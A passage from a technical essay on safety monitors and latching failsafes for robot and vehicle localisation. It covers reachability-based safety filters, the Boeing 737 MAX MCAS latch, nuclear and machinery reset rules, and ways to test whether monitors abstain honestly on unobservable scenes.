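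The calculation is similar to the one for the corridor robot's stopping distance, but $\varepsilon$ covers only the drone's movement. If Safeguard's own position estimate put the drone 5 m further inside the area than it really was, the drone could end up 5 m beyond the boundary.

Dill and colleagues proved many of Safeguard's core functions correct, including one that checks whether a line crosses the edge of an area. The proofs assume numbers of unlimited precision, which computers don't have, so the team also ran the code on 500 areas with 200 test points each. When the code and the mathematical specification disagreed about whether a point was inside an area, the team checked that the point was very close to an edge.

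### Shared inputs

A monitor can run on its own processor and still depend on the system it checks. Suppose the corridor robot's odometry software also calculates its protection level, and a fault makes the wheel counter miss half its pulses. The software then calculates half the correct value for both the distance and the protection level. The monitor doesn't trigger until the robot has travelled 7.3 m, when its estimated position is off by about 3.7 m.

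A timer would catch this fault. If the motors cannot drive the robot faster than 1 m/s, the timer can stop it 3.7 seconds after its position was last known, whatever the wheel counter reads. The robot would sometimes stop early, because the timer would also run while the robot was moving slowly.

Even a few faults shared by an estimator and its monitor can make undetected failures much more frequent. Suppose the estimator fails on 1 trip in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1 failure in 1,000. If the two are independent, an undetected failure happens on about 1 trip in a million. But if 5% of the estimator's failures come from a shared input that also misleads the monitor, it happens on about 51 trips in a million.

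Separate GPS receivers have this problem because the same jamming or reflected signals can affect both. Dill and colleagues therefore designed Safeguard to accept a second positioning system and tested one that uses transmitters on the ground. They also considered running Safeguard's software on a drone's existing high-grade sensors, but acknowledged that losing independence would reduce the assurance Safeguard provides.

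### The VAIPOSA safety cage

VAIPOSA, a project funded by the European Space Agency, combines two sources of position for a car, one using satellites and the other using a pair of cameras with neural networks that find and match features in the images. *A Safety Cage for Reliable GNSS and AI-based PNT*, a report by Gomez, Griggio and colleagues for the SAFECOMP 2026 conference, describes the monitor that assesses both sources and gives each a weight between 0 and 1. A Kalman filter uses these weights to combine the sources.

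Rules in temporal logic can set a weight to zero. The satellite rule is

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,\,3]}\; hpl < th$$

where $hpl$ is the horizontal protection level and $th$ depends on the width of the road. Other rules cover frozen images and cameras that stop responding for ten seconds. If both weights are zero, the monitor sends the car's controller a critical alarm, but the design leaves the response to the controller.

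In the frozen-image rule, the formula differs from its description. Gomez and colleagues write the rule as $\mathbf{G}_{[0,\,2]}\,\lnot frozen$ and explain that an image must not remain frozen for two seconds. Read literally, the formula forbids even a momentary freeze in that interval. The description matches $\mathbf{F}_{[0,\,2]}\,\lnot frozen$, which requires the image to be unfrozen at some point in the interval. A one-second freeze within the interval would violate the first formula but satisfy the second, so a test could use it to distinguish them.

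Gomez and colleagues ran 360 simulated drives, each with a satellite or camera fault. They calculated a root-mean-square position error for each drive:

| System | Median error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 20.1 m | 3,140 m |
| Cameras only | 16.2 m | 1,094 m |
| Both, with fixed weights | 6.1 m | 660 m |
| Both, with the safety cage | 4.9 m | 84 m |

The safety cage greatly reduced the worst errors, but 4.9 m is still more than eight times the 0.57 m limit that Reid and colleagues derived for a car on a motorway. The results compare position errors and don't count false alarms or missed detections. Gomez and colleagues tuned the rules by hand on some of the test scenarios, so the rules may perform worse on new ones. The combined position doesn't yet have a protection level of its own.

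The two sources use different sensors, so one fault is less likely to affect both. But the monitor gets much of its evidence from the sources themselves, including the satellite protection level and the cameras' covariance. If a source's reported uncertainty is too low, the monitor may rely on that source too much.

### Allowing for estimation error in advance

The 0.42 m threshold was easy to calculate because the robot drives straight and its uncertainty grows steadily. A drone flying around an obstacle can turn, and its uncertainty may depend on its route. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* calculates the states from which a vehicle could be forced into a failure, such as a collision, even with the best possible control. A *safety filter* uses the result to override the normal controller before the vehicle enters one of those states. The standard method assumes the vehicle's state is known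 exactly.

Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, add the estimate and its covariance to the calculation. They enlarge the region to avoid according to the current uncertainty:

$$\ell(z) = l(\hat p) - \kappa\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma)}$$

Here $l(\hat p)$ is the distance from the estimated position to the failure region, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the position, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is its largest eigenvalue. The square root of that eigenvalue is the standard deviation in the most uncertain direction, and $\kappa$ is the number of standard deviations to allow for. With a standard deviation of 10 cm and $\kappa$ = 3, the vehicle keeps its estimated position at least 30 cm from the failure region.

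The calculation also accounts for how the estimate may change, by treating each innovation as the move of an opponent who can choose the most harmful value within $\kappa$ standard deviations. The filter can then react before a run of unfavourable measurements leaves the vehicle without a safe option.

Paudel and Borquez prove that, in two dimensions, while the filter classifies a state as safe, the vehicle's true position is outside the failure region with a probability of at least 98.9% for $\kappa$ = 3 and at least 86.5% for $\kappa$ = 2. The proof assumes that position errors follow a bell curve centred on zero and that the covariance is correct or too large. If the reported standard deviation were 75 times too small, as Fast-LIO2's was on easy recordings, the guaranteed probability for $\kappa$ = 3 would fall to less than 0.1%.

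The guarantee also applies to each moment separately. If a trip contained ten moments with independent errors, the chance of at least one failure could be about 10%. These are the collision rates in simulation for $\kappa$ = 3:

| Simulation | Standard filter | Largest fixed margin | Estimation-aware filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a pursuer | 24–30% | 4–7% | 0.1–2.5% |
| Drone passing an obstacle | 71% | 0% | 0% |
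| Car passing an obstacle | 61% | 0% | 0% |

The ranges cover three levels of initial uncertainty. In the pursuit, the highest collision rate was 2.5%. This can exceed the guarantee's limit of 1.1% because that limit applies to any one moment, while each run lasted up to five seconds. The new filter intervened in 91–100% of those runs, partly because Paudel and Borquez chose very noisy sensors. For the car, a large fixed margin prevented collisions just as well, but it intervened in 49% of time steps, while the new filter intervened in 29%.

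The software uses a neural network to approximate the unsafe region, because an exact calculation with so many variables would be too slow. In a simplified case that Paudel and Borquez could also solve on a grid, the network classified 4–9% of the unsafe region as safe. The guarantee that the filter can keep the vehicle out of the unsafe region applies to the exact solution, so these errors weaken that guarantee.

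### Treating uncertain predictions as failures

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a safety filter for robots with cameras that doesn't need a position estimate with a covariance. UNISafe uses a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each possible action. Such a model can be wrong about situations missing from its training data. In one example, a simulated car drove into an unfamiliar danger zone, and the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

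UNISafe trains several networks to make the same prediction and measures how much they disagree. If the disagreement $u$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, it counts the prediction as a failure:

$$\ell = \min\{\ell_{\text{known}},\; c\,(\epsilon - u)\}$$

A negative $\ell$ means failure. The first term covers dangers the model has learned to recognise, and $c$ is a positive scaling constant. UNISafe uses reachability to find actions that avoid both known dangers and highly uncertain predictions. The robot can therefore turn away before it reaches an unfamiliar situation, where it might have no reliable fallback.

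Seo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ by conformal prediction, using whole runs kept out of the training data. If both of the method's error rates were set to 5%, there would be at least a 95% probability that no more than 5% of a new run's steps would be wrongly flagged as unfamiliar. This assumes the new run comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. The guarantee limits false alarms in familiar conditions, but it doesn't limit how often UNISafe misses an unfamiliar danger or how often the robot fails.

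The choice of threshold can greatly affect the share of unsafe states identified. In a simulated driving task, the calibrated threshold identified 95% of unsafe states, and raising it by 0.3 reduced this to 43%.

Seo and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that had to pull out the middle block of a stack without toppling the top one. Across 1,000 starting positions, it failed in 41% of attempts without a filter, 30% with a filter that ignored uncertainty and 20% with UNISafe. The share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 1% to 8%. A version that also counted ordinary randomness as uncertainty failed in 18% of attempts but ran out of time in 28%.

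Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the world model can be wrong even in familiar conditions. They assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that no unknown disturbances occur. In the corridor, UNISafe would have the same weakness as the image check PaRCE, because the blank walls would look familiar wherever the robot was.

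## Why should a failsafe latch, and when may it be released?

A system that enters a fallback also needs a rule for when to resume normal operation. The simplest rule has no memory, so the fallback is active while the trigger condition is true and ends as soon as it becomes false.

Suppose a fault in the corridor robot lasts 10 s, and its monitor checks ten times a second and detects the fault on 90% of checks. Without a latch, the robot would resume driving on about 10 of the 100 checks. Assume it starts from rest each time and accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s². If the misses are scattered at random, it makes about nine brief starts and covers roughly 12 cm in total. If the ten misses come in a row, it accelerates for a full second before braking and covers 1 m using an unreliable position estimate.

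*Hysteresis* means using separate thresholds for stopping and resuming. Suppose weak radio fixes make the robot's protection level waver between 0.40 and 0.44 m, around its stopping threshold of 0.42 m. A robot with only that threshold would stop and start repeatedly, while one with a resuming threshold of 0.20 m would stay stopped until the level fell that far. The lower threshold also lets the robot drive farther if the fixes cease after it restarts, about 3.2 m on wheel odometry from 0.20 m compared with only 1.1 m from 0.40 m.

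Hysteresis does not help with missed checks, because a monitor that misses a fault may give a reading far below both thresholds. A timer can help by requiring, for example, ten good checks in a row before the robot resumes. If each check has a 1 in 10 chance of missing the fault and the misses are independent, the chance that any particular ten checks all miss it is 1 in 10 billion. If the misses share a cause, ten in a row can be almost as likely as one.

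A *latch* keeps the fallback active even if later readings are good, so the monitor has to detect the fault only once. However, each false alarm also lasts until someone clears it. If a robot has one false alarm every 10 operating hours and a manual reset takes 15 minutes, it spends 0.25 / 10.25, or about 2.4%, of its total time waiting, which is 35 minutes a day if it works around the clock. An automatic release after 30 seconds would reduce the figure to about 0.08%.

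Whether a failsafe should latch depends on how often an automatic release would let the robot drive off with a bad estimate. Suppose we assign a loss of 10 to a 15-minute stop with a latch, 0.3 to a 30-second stop with automatic release, and 10,000 to a harmful error. Latching then has the lower expected loss if more than about one alarm in 1,000 would lead to a harmful error after an automatic release.

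### The latch as a state machine

A latched failsafe for the robot needs three states:

| State | What the robot does | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | Drives normally | A trip moves it to Tripped |
| Tripped | Brakes and stays stopped | A reset moves it to Ready, if the release conditions hold |
| Ready | Stays stopped | A start command moves it to Operating, and a new trip moves it back to Tripped |

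The software updates the latch at every check:

$$L_{\text{next}} = T \lor \big(L \land \lnot(R \land C)\big)$$

$L$ means that the latch is set, $T$ that the trip condition is present, $R$ that someone has given a reset, $C$ that the release conditions hold, and $\land$ means "and". The release conditions always require the trip condition to have cleared, so a reset given before then has no effect.

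The software should accept only a new press of the button, because a jammed button would otherwise clear the latch as soon as the conditions held. It should also store $L$ in memory that survives a loss of power, so that staff cannot clear the latch by switching the robot off and on.

Testers can check a log against the same requirement in temporal logic:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(T \rightarrow (fallback \;\mathbf{W}\; (R \land C))\big)$$

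The symbol $\mathbf{W}$ means "weak until". The fallback must continue until someone gives a valid reset, and must continue indefinitely if nobody does.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 on board. In both accidents, false readings from a single sensor repeatedly activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

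*Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020), from the US aviation regulator, explains what MCAS does. The MAX's engines are larger than its predecessor's and mounted higher and further forward, which makes the control column feel too light at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wings meet the air. MCAS then moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, so the pilot has to pull harder on the column. It works only in manual flight with the flaps up.

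The original MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. One command could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. A pilot could stop the movement with the electric trim switch on the control wheel, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again if the sensor still read high five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser by a further fixed amount, whatever its current position, so repeated commands could exceed what the pilots could counter with the column.

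FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) requires new software that compares the aircraft's two sensors. Under the directive, if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees "for a specified period of time", the software disables MCAS "for the remainder of the flight", along with the rest of the Speed Trim System, which adjusts the stabiliser as the aircraft's speed changes. Warning lights alert the crew, and the airline must repair the fault before the aircraft flies again. The directive does not give the length of the specified period, so an outsider cannot work out how long a bad reading could affect MCAS before the latch sets.

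Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for sensor tolerances and for brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. A separate cockpit message, AOA DISAGREE, appears only if the readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. A steady difference of 7 degrees would therefore disable MCAS and light the SPEED TRIM FAIL warning, but would not trigger AOA DISAGREE.

The software needs a latch as well as a comparison because a second failure can make the sensors agree on a wrong reading. If a bird breaks the vane off one sensor, a counterweight inside falls and the sensor reports a high angle. The two sensors then disagree, and MCAS shuts down. If the other vane later breaks in the same way, both sensors report a high angle and may agree again. Without a latch to keep MCAS off after the first disagreement, it could turn back on and push the nose down.

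Other parts of the new MCAS use weaker forms of memory:

| Part of MCAS | What resets it |
|---|---|
| The limit of one nose-down activation per high-angle event | The angle of attack falls well below the activation threshold (hysteresis) |
| The reference position for the limit on total stabiliser movement | One minute on autopilot, or five minutes of manual flight below the threshold (timer) |
| The shutdown after the sensors disagree | Maintenance after the flight (latch) |

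This division is sensible because a healthy aircraft can reach a high angle of attack several times in one flight and may need MCAS each time. A lasting disagreement between the sensors suggests broken hardware, which is unlikely to recover during the flight. The software also disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if the stabiliser reaches the limit on total movement.

The directive's summary describes MCAS as needing both sensors to activate, but if the electronics detect an electrical failure in one sensor's circuit, they mark its data as invalid and MCAS continues with the other sensor. Several organisations and individuals, including the British Airline Pilots Association, objected to this. The FAA replied that a second, undetected failure on the same flight would be extremely improbable, and that even then MCAS would activate only once and the pilots could control the aircraft with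 the column alone. That answer is reasonable, but the protection then comes from the limit on what MCAS can do, since there is no second sensor to compare.

Some commenters wanted a third sensor so that the software could outvote a faulty one and keep MCAS running. The FAA did not require a third sensor because the aircraft can fly and land safely without MCAS.

### Older rules for nuclear plants and machinery

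Engineers required latches long before they wrote software for drones and robots. IEEE 603, a standard for safety systems in nuclear power plants, requires a protective action to run to completion once it starts. An operator must then act deliberately to return the system to normal. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the older term "seal-in" for the latch, and its *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) tells reviewers to look for seal-in features in a plant's logic diagrams. An earlier guide, the US Atomic Energy Commission's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions*, applies the same rule to actions that operators start by hand.

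A failsafe should latch because its own action can return a reading to normal while the fault remains. For example, if a pipe breaks, a low water level in the reactor can start the emergency cooling pumps. The water they add raises the level, so a rule without memory could switch them off while the pipe is still leaking.

US regulations require the 1991 edition of IEEE 603 for applications filed since May 1999. Many older plants may follow either that edition or a predecessor. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposed adding the 2018 edition, which also requires designers to address failures with a common cause.

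Machinery rules separate the reset from the restart. Under the European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), an emergency stop must remain in force until someone deliberately disengages the device, and disengaging it must only permit a restart, not cause one. The robot's Ready state keeps these two steps separate. The separation matters because the person who resets a machine may be standing next to it, or may be unable to see a colleague on the other side. Safety standards for machine controls similarly require that resetting a guard or sensor be a separate, deliberate action, work only if all the safeguards are operating, and not itself cause movement.

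Not every stop needs to latch. MiR's *Safety functions overview*, a manual for its mobile robots, describes a robot that stops when it exceeds its speed limit and stays stopped until someone presses its Restart button. Excess speed suggests that something is wrong with the robot, so a person should look at it. If a robot stops because someone has walked in front of it, the cause lies outside the robot, and its scanner can confirm when the path is clear. An automatic restart after a short delay is much easier to justify in that case.

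### Why a normal reading is weak evidence

A normal reading is not enough to release the latch, because an error can outlast the fault that caused it. Suppose the corridor robot's wheels spin on a wet patch and add 0.8 m to its estimated position. Once the wheels grip again, every new reading from the wheel counter is normal, but the estimated position is still wrong by 0.8 m.

Stopping can also hide the fault. Wheels that slip when they drive the robot do not slip when it is standing still, so the wheel counter and inertial sensors will both indicate zero speed. The robot could pass a check that compares them for an hour without producing any evidence about whether the wheels will slip when it moves again.

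An estimator can also make the disagreement disappear by adopting the faulty data, as ArduPilot's filter does when it resets to a GPS position that has jumped.

A return to normal readings can be weak evidence that a robot's position is correct. Suppose the robot's position is wrong after half of its alarms, and the readings return to normal in 90% of those cases and 95% of the others. A return to normal then lowers the chance of a wrong position only from 50% to about 49%. Suppose the robot then checks its position against a surveyed marker on the wall. If a correct position passes this check 99% of the time and a wrong one passes 0.1% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of a wrong position to about 0.1%.

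The marker shows where the robot is now, but not whether the fault will return. *Resetting Protective Devices*, guidance for facility operators, sets a higher standard, under which they should understand and correct the cause before they reset the device. They should also understand how the device works and at what value it trips. This is a good rule for a broken part, but staff may never find the cause of a brief burst of radio interference. In that case they could release the robot after a position check, restrict it to a low speed for a while, and record the alarm in case it recurs.

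Correcting the cause must include testing the correction. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had abnormal sensor readings and unwanted stabiliser movements. The crew used cut-out switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor, which disabled MCAS, and landed safely. The aircraft then took off again with the fault still present.

Indonesian investigators found that an earlier repair had miscalibrated the aircraft's replacement sensor. They could not establish that mechanics had performed the installation test properly. The FAA reports that the existing test procedure would have revealed the error. Before returning a MAX to service, airlines had to use a fixture to hold each sensor's vane at known angles and check the readings. This check is much better evidence that a sensor works than a record that someone fitted a new part.

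### Who may release the latch

The right person depends on the cause of the trip and on who can obtain the evidence. For the corridor robot, the rules could be:

| Cause of the stop | Who may release it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty grew as expected with distance | The robot's software | A new fix from a surveyed marker |
| Wheels and radio fixes disagreed | Trained warehouse staff | A marker check, and an inspection of the floor and wheels |
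| The monitor received invalid data | A technician | A repair, followed by a test that makes the monitor trip |

The first case needs no latch, since the monitor worked as intended and nothing is broken. But waiting will not reduce the robot's uncertainty, so it has to creep to a marker with its laser protection active, or staff have to move it there.

A remote supervisor may lack the evidence needed to release the latch. EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 allows a supervisor to start an autonomous machine remotely only if they can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. This protects people near the machine but does little to help the supervisor confirm a robot's position in a featureless corridor, because a camera view of two blank walls would not show whether the robot was 10 m or 11 m along.

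People also become less careful when they have to reset the same latch often. *Fault tolerance*, by the safety-equipment company Pilz, warns that unwanted stops give people an incentive to tamper with safeguards. Pilz has a commercial interest here because it sells alternatives to immediate shutdown, but the incentive is real. A worker who has cleared 50 false alarms may press the button on the next one without checking anything. The software should therefore test the release conditions itself and not accept the button press as proof that someone has checked them.

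The software should also count the trips. If false alarms arrive independently at an average of one every 10 hours, the chance of three or more in a particular hour is about 1 in 6,500. Three trips in an hour are good evidence of a real fault, even if the robot passed its checks after each one. The software could then refuse another reset from warehouse staff and require a technician. Nuclear regulators make a similar demand. NRC's *Issue 75 Generic Implications ATWS Events Salem Nuclear Plant* lists a review after every reactor trip among the measures for nuclear plants after the trip failures at Salem.

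### When a permanent latch is dangerous

The FAA accepted the MCAS latch because an aircraft can continue to fly and land safely without MCAS. If an aircraft does need a system for continued safe flight and landing, that system must remain available after a single failure, so one failure must not latch it off. An aircraft's only source of attitude is such a system. Ariane 501 was lost after its inertial units, which supplied its attitude data, shut down permanently.

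Two latches can also work against each other. A nuclear plant's emergency pump may have a protective device that switches it off to prevent damage. NRC's *Issue 110 Equipment Protective Devices Engineered Safety Features* explains that operators must reset some of these devices before restarting the equipment, and that false trips may complicate recovery from an accident. The seal-in keeps the demand for cooling active, while the pump's own latch keeps the pump off. During an accident, risking damage to the pump could be better than going without cooling.

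Designers can reduce the danger by latching a state estimate out of normal use while keeping it available. Suppose a drone rejects its GPS after the reported position jumps, and continues with velocity from a downward-facing camera. It then crosses a lake, where the camera has no features to track. With GPS completely blocked, the drone can only drift or come down in the water. If the latch blocks GPS only for the mission, the drone can still use it, with a wide error bound, to reach the shore and land.

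Similarly, the latch on a stopped car should prevent the car from resuming its journey but still allow a supervised move out of a live lane, such as the one EU rules permit at up to 6 km/h.

Manual release also fails if too many vehicles need it at once. If jamming latched the failsafe on 1,500 robotaxis and each reset took one person 15 minutes, a staff of 50 would need seven and a half hours to release them all. The company could shorten this by confirming once, for the whole fleet, that the jamming had ended. Each car would still have to check its position against something other than the satellite signal, such as mapped kerbs and signs, before it moved.

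## How can abstention be tested on scenes where the state cannot be known?

A monitor that always abstains never lets a robot act on a bad estimate, so a count of caught failures doesn't show that a monitor works. *Honest abstention* means the system abstains because its measurements do not determine the state, and acts when they do. To test for it, engineers need scenes where the measurements determine the state, scenes where they don't, and a reliable label for each scene.

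Few scenes contain no information at all about the state, so the label "unobservable" needs a threshold. For the corridor robot, engineers could call a scene unobservable if the sensors cannot fix the robot's position along the corridor to within 0.5 m at the required risk. The label then applies only to that quantity and that task.

Suppose a test has 1,000 scenes, 200 of them unobservable. The robot's position estimate is wrong in those 200 and right in the other 800.

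| Monitor | Unobservable scenes caught | False alarms | Coverage | Share of actions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100% | 20% |
| Always abstains | 200 | 800 | 0% | No actions |
| Abstains on a random 22% of scenes | 44 | 176 | 78% | 20% |
| Working monitor | 180 | 40 | 78% | 2.6% |

The working monitor abstains on 90% of unobservable scenes and 5% of observable ones, so the robot acts on 780 scenes, 20 of which are unobservable. Random abstention with the same coverage leaves the error rate at 20%. The gap between the working monitor's two abstention rates is 85 percentage points. This gap is a simple measure of how well a monitor distinguishes unobservable scenes from observable ones, because it is zero for a monitor that abstains always or at random.

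### Where the labels come from

If the labels depend on the monitor's own evidence, the test only measures whether the monitor is consistent with itself. Engineers can get independent labels by surveying the robot's position, working from known geometry, or removing the features that determine the position.

A surveyed position gives the true error, but the error does not show whether the scene is observable. After 25 m on wheel odometry, the corridor robot's position estimate still has a 68% chance of being within 0.5 m of its true position. A test that labelled scenes by error would count most abstentions at that point as false alarms, although the robot had no way to know its estimate was right.

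Test designers can use a scene's geometry to label which questions cannot be answered from a given view. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called SpatialUncertain from computer-generated rooms in which they knew the position of every object. To measure how much of an object is hidden, they render the view with and without the furniture in front of it and compare how many of the object's pixels are visible. If less than 5% remain visible, they treat the object as fully hidden. Whether a model should abstain also depends on the question. If a lamp is hidden, a model can answer whether the lamp is visible, but not whether it is left of the sofa.

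Engineers can apply the definition of observability directly in a real corridor. They park the robot on a surveyed mark, record 100 laser scans, move it 0.5 m along the corridor and record another 100. If a good classifier cannot tell the two sets apart, the laser cannot determine the robot's position to within 0.5 m there. They should also try larger moves, because in an aisle with identical shelf posts the scans may match again after 2 m.

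Agreement between estimators is a poor substitute for these labels, as with the drone flights that Lanegger and colleagues labelled. Disagreement is more useful because at least one of the answers must be wrong. Zhang and colleagues used this to test models on real photographs. They showed the models two objects from two viewpoints and asked each time which object was physically larger. GPT-5-mini gave contradictory answers for 30 of 35 pairs, which showed, without anyone measuring the objects, that it was wrong at least once for each of those 30.

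Labels based on agreement can even make a test score a worse monitor above a better one. Suppose that in 50 of the 200 unobservable scenes, two estimators share the same error and agree. The labels would mark those 50 scenes as healthy. A perfect monitor would abstain on all 200, and the test would count 50 of those abstentions as false alarms. A monitor that missed the shared error would abstain on only 150 and get a perfect score.

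### A paired test in the corridor

The clearest evidence comes from *matched pairs* of scenes that differ only in whether the measurements determine the state. Suppose a team fixes reflective markers to the corridor wall every 3 m, at surveyed positions on the robot's map. Under the rule for the corridor robot, the protection level reaches the stopping threshold 3.7 m after the last fix. With every marker exposed, the robot should drive the whole corridor. If the team hides one marker, the robot should come to rest about 4.4 m after the last marker it detected.

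The team must also stop the monitor from recognising the cover. If the team hides the marker with a panel in one run, it should hang the same panel beside the marker in the other. The floor, speed, starting point and lighting should be the same in both runs.

Scoring scenes in pairs gives no credit for always abstaining. *Dr. No* (2026) describes one such measure, *dual accuracy*, which is used by MM-UPD, a benchmark of questions about images. A model gets credit only if it answers the solvable question correctly and abstains on its unsolvable partner. On 100 pairs of corridor scenes, a monitor that always abstained would be right on half the scenes but none of the pairs. A monitor that tossed a coin for each scene would get about 25 pairs right. One that was right on 90% of unobservable scenes and 95% of observable ones would get about 86 pairs right, if its mistakes were independent.

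A monitor may also react to something that merely tends to accompany unobservable scenes, such as darkness. To check, the team can vary the lighting and the marker separately:

| | Lights on | Lights off |
|---|---|---|
| Marker exposed | Should drive on | Should drive on |
| Marker hidden | Should stop | Should stop |

The laser supplies its own light, so the correct response depends only on the marker. A monitor that reacted only to darkness would be right in two of the four combinations of lighting and marker. If the team had tested only bright scenes with the marker and dark scenes without it, the same monitor would have scored 100%. For a robot that navigates by camera, switching off the lights removes information, so the team should instead dim the lights or blur the image slightly, and confirm that the marker is still legible in the recorded images.

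The team should tune the monitor in one building and test it in another. Splitting one recording at random would make the test unfair, because the test scenes would be almost identical to those used for tuning. At 1 m/s and ten scans a second, neighbouring scans are only 10 cm apart.

Some test runs should give the robot false information. The team can make the radio fixes drift by 2 cm a second, put a wet plate under the wheels, repeat an old laser scan or shift its timestamp. Because the team knows exactly when each fault starts, it can measure how long the robot takes to react. With the radio drift from the earlier example, the position error passes 0.5 m after about 27 seconds, so the robot must stop before then. The monitor's designers should not know every fault in advance, or they may build a separate detector for each one.

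### Deliberately losing the robot

ASTM's *New Practice for Implementing Forcibly Unlocalized Conditions on A-UGV Test Methods* (2023) proposes a standard test for driverless ground vehicles that have lost track of their position on the map. Testers can switch a vehicle off, move it and switch it on again. They then measure its performance at the start and on the way to its goal. The test is meant for manufacturers, installers and users, who could run it in a laboratory or on site. They must record the vehicle's configuration and the environmental conditions.

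Moving the vehicle is a good way to create a labelled fault, because the testers know how far they moved it. But the proposal is meant to confirm that the vehicle's performance is repeatable and as intended, and it does not define what the vehicle should do. A vehicle could drive off in the wrong direction every time and still be repeatable, so buyers would need to check that the intended response is safe.

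The control run should also give the robot different sensor data from the test run. Suppose testers switch off the corridor robot at the 10 m mark, push it 3 m forward and switch it on. The wheel counter records nothing while the power is off, and the laser readings are the same at both positions. If the control run is the same test without the push, the sensors produce the same data. No monitor could then abstain in one run and act in the other, so it should abstain in both. A better control is to push the robot the same 3 m to a place where it can detect a marker. There it should correct its position and continue.

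### Shortcuts that give the label away

A test can also reveal its labels by accident. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) checked for this problem in benchmarks for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They gave small classifiers only part of the input and trained them to predict whether a question was answerable.

In one category of the TUBench benchmark, a classifier was right 99.67% of the time from the image alone. TUBench created unanswerable questions about tables by blanking out cells, so a model only had to notice the blanks. In MM-UPD, a classifier given the question and answer options, but no image, was right 90% of the time. Pairing therefore doesn't guarantee a fair test, since a model could get both halves of many pairs right from the wording alone.

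He and Chen built a replacement, VAD-R, from unedited photographs and removed questions whose wording gave the answer away. Both kinds of classifier then scored about 48%, close to chance. However, they had filtered the questions with the same kind of classifier they used to test the wording, so a different one might still find clues there.

Training can teach a model such a shortcut. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, trained a model on their own benchmark of questions for household robots. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of abstentions that were correct) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained):

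| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Questions with the right images | 86.1% |
| Questions with random images | 85.5% |
| Questions only | 86.5% |
| Questions only, with a simple classifier based on word frequencies | 85.8% |

The model had learned that words such as "who" often appear in unanswerable questions, but almost nothing about when the images contained the answer.

The corridor test uses the same task in every run and changes only the scene, so the wording gives no clues to the label, but the scene still can. The team can check for visual clues by training a classifier on only brightness, sharpness and time of day. If the classifier predicts the labels better than chance, the team needs more scenes that break the pattern, such as dark corridors with a marker and bright ones without.

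### Recordings of degenerate places

Staged tests cover few places, so engineers also use public recordings. *Heterogeneous LiDAR Dataset for Benchmarking Robust Localization in Diverse Degenerate Scenarios* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes GEODE, a dataset of 64 recordings covering more than 64 km across flat ground, stairs, metro tunnels, off-road terrain, inland waterways, urban tunnels and bridges. The data come from three different laser scanners, so a team can check whether a monitor tuned for one works with another.

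Chen and colleagues list the directions in which laser positioning is degenerate in each setting. In a metro tunnel, these are movement along the tunnel and rotation about its axis. But the labels describe the setting as a whole, and a tunnel may have a side passage that lets the system determine its position for a few seconds. A team that wanted to count false alarms would have to label individual moments.

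Most of the reference positions come from independent equipment: motion-capture cameras on flat ground, a laser tracker in the metro tunnels, and combined satellite and inertial units outdoors. On the stairs, Chen and colleagues had to match the robot's laser scans to an accurate map. The matching failed for the scanner with the narrowest view, so its recording has no accurate reference path. In the urban tunnels, where satellite signals are blocked, the reference must depend mainly on inertial sensors, whose errors grow with time.

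The metro recordings come close to matched pairs. Some tunnels were built with a tunnelling shield and have smooth walls, while others have rough, irregular walls. Fast-LIO2 broke down or was more than 100 m out on all ten smooth-walled recordings. It failed on one of the 13 rough-walled recordings and had an error below 2 m on the other 12. The tunnels may differ in other ways, but we would expect this result if the shape of the walls determines whether a laser can fix the robot's position.

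Every method that Chen and colleagues ran on the three bridges failed. The cables and street lights contained information about position along the bridge, but the methods gave it too little weight among thousands of repetitive points. A monitor would be right to reject those estimates. However, the scenes should not count as unobservable, because a better estimator might have worked with the same sensors.

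*SubT-MRS Dataset* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2023) covers a wider range of conditions, with over 500 hours and 100 km of recordings from wheeled, legged and flying robots. Its 30 scenes include featureless corridors, caves, smoke, dust and snow. Testing a monitor on these conditions separately can help show whether it reacts to missing geometry or only to poor images.

Its reference paths are less independent than those from GEODE's laser tracker. A survey scanner with a range error of 2 mm produced the maps, but the paths also use camera and laser odometry. In a featureless corridor, matching scans to the map cannot fix forward position, so the reference relies on the same kinds of estimate that a team might be testing. Zhao and colleagues checked the paths by rebuilding each map from them and comparing it with the survey. This check is weakest in uniform corridors, where the reference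 is most likely to be wrong, because sliding a scan along the corridor hardly changes the rebuilt map.

### The Stanford diagram

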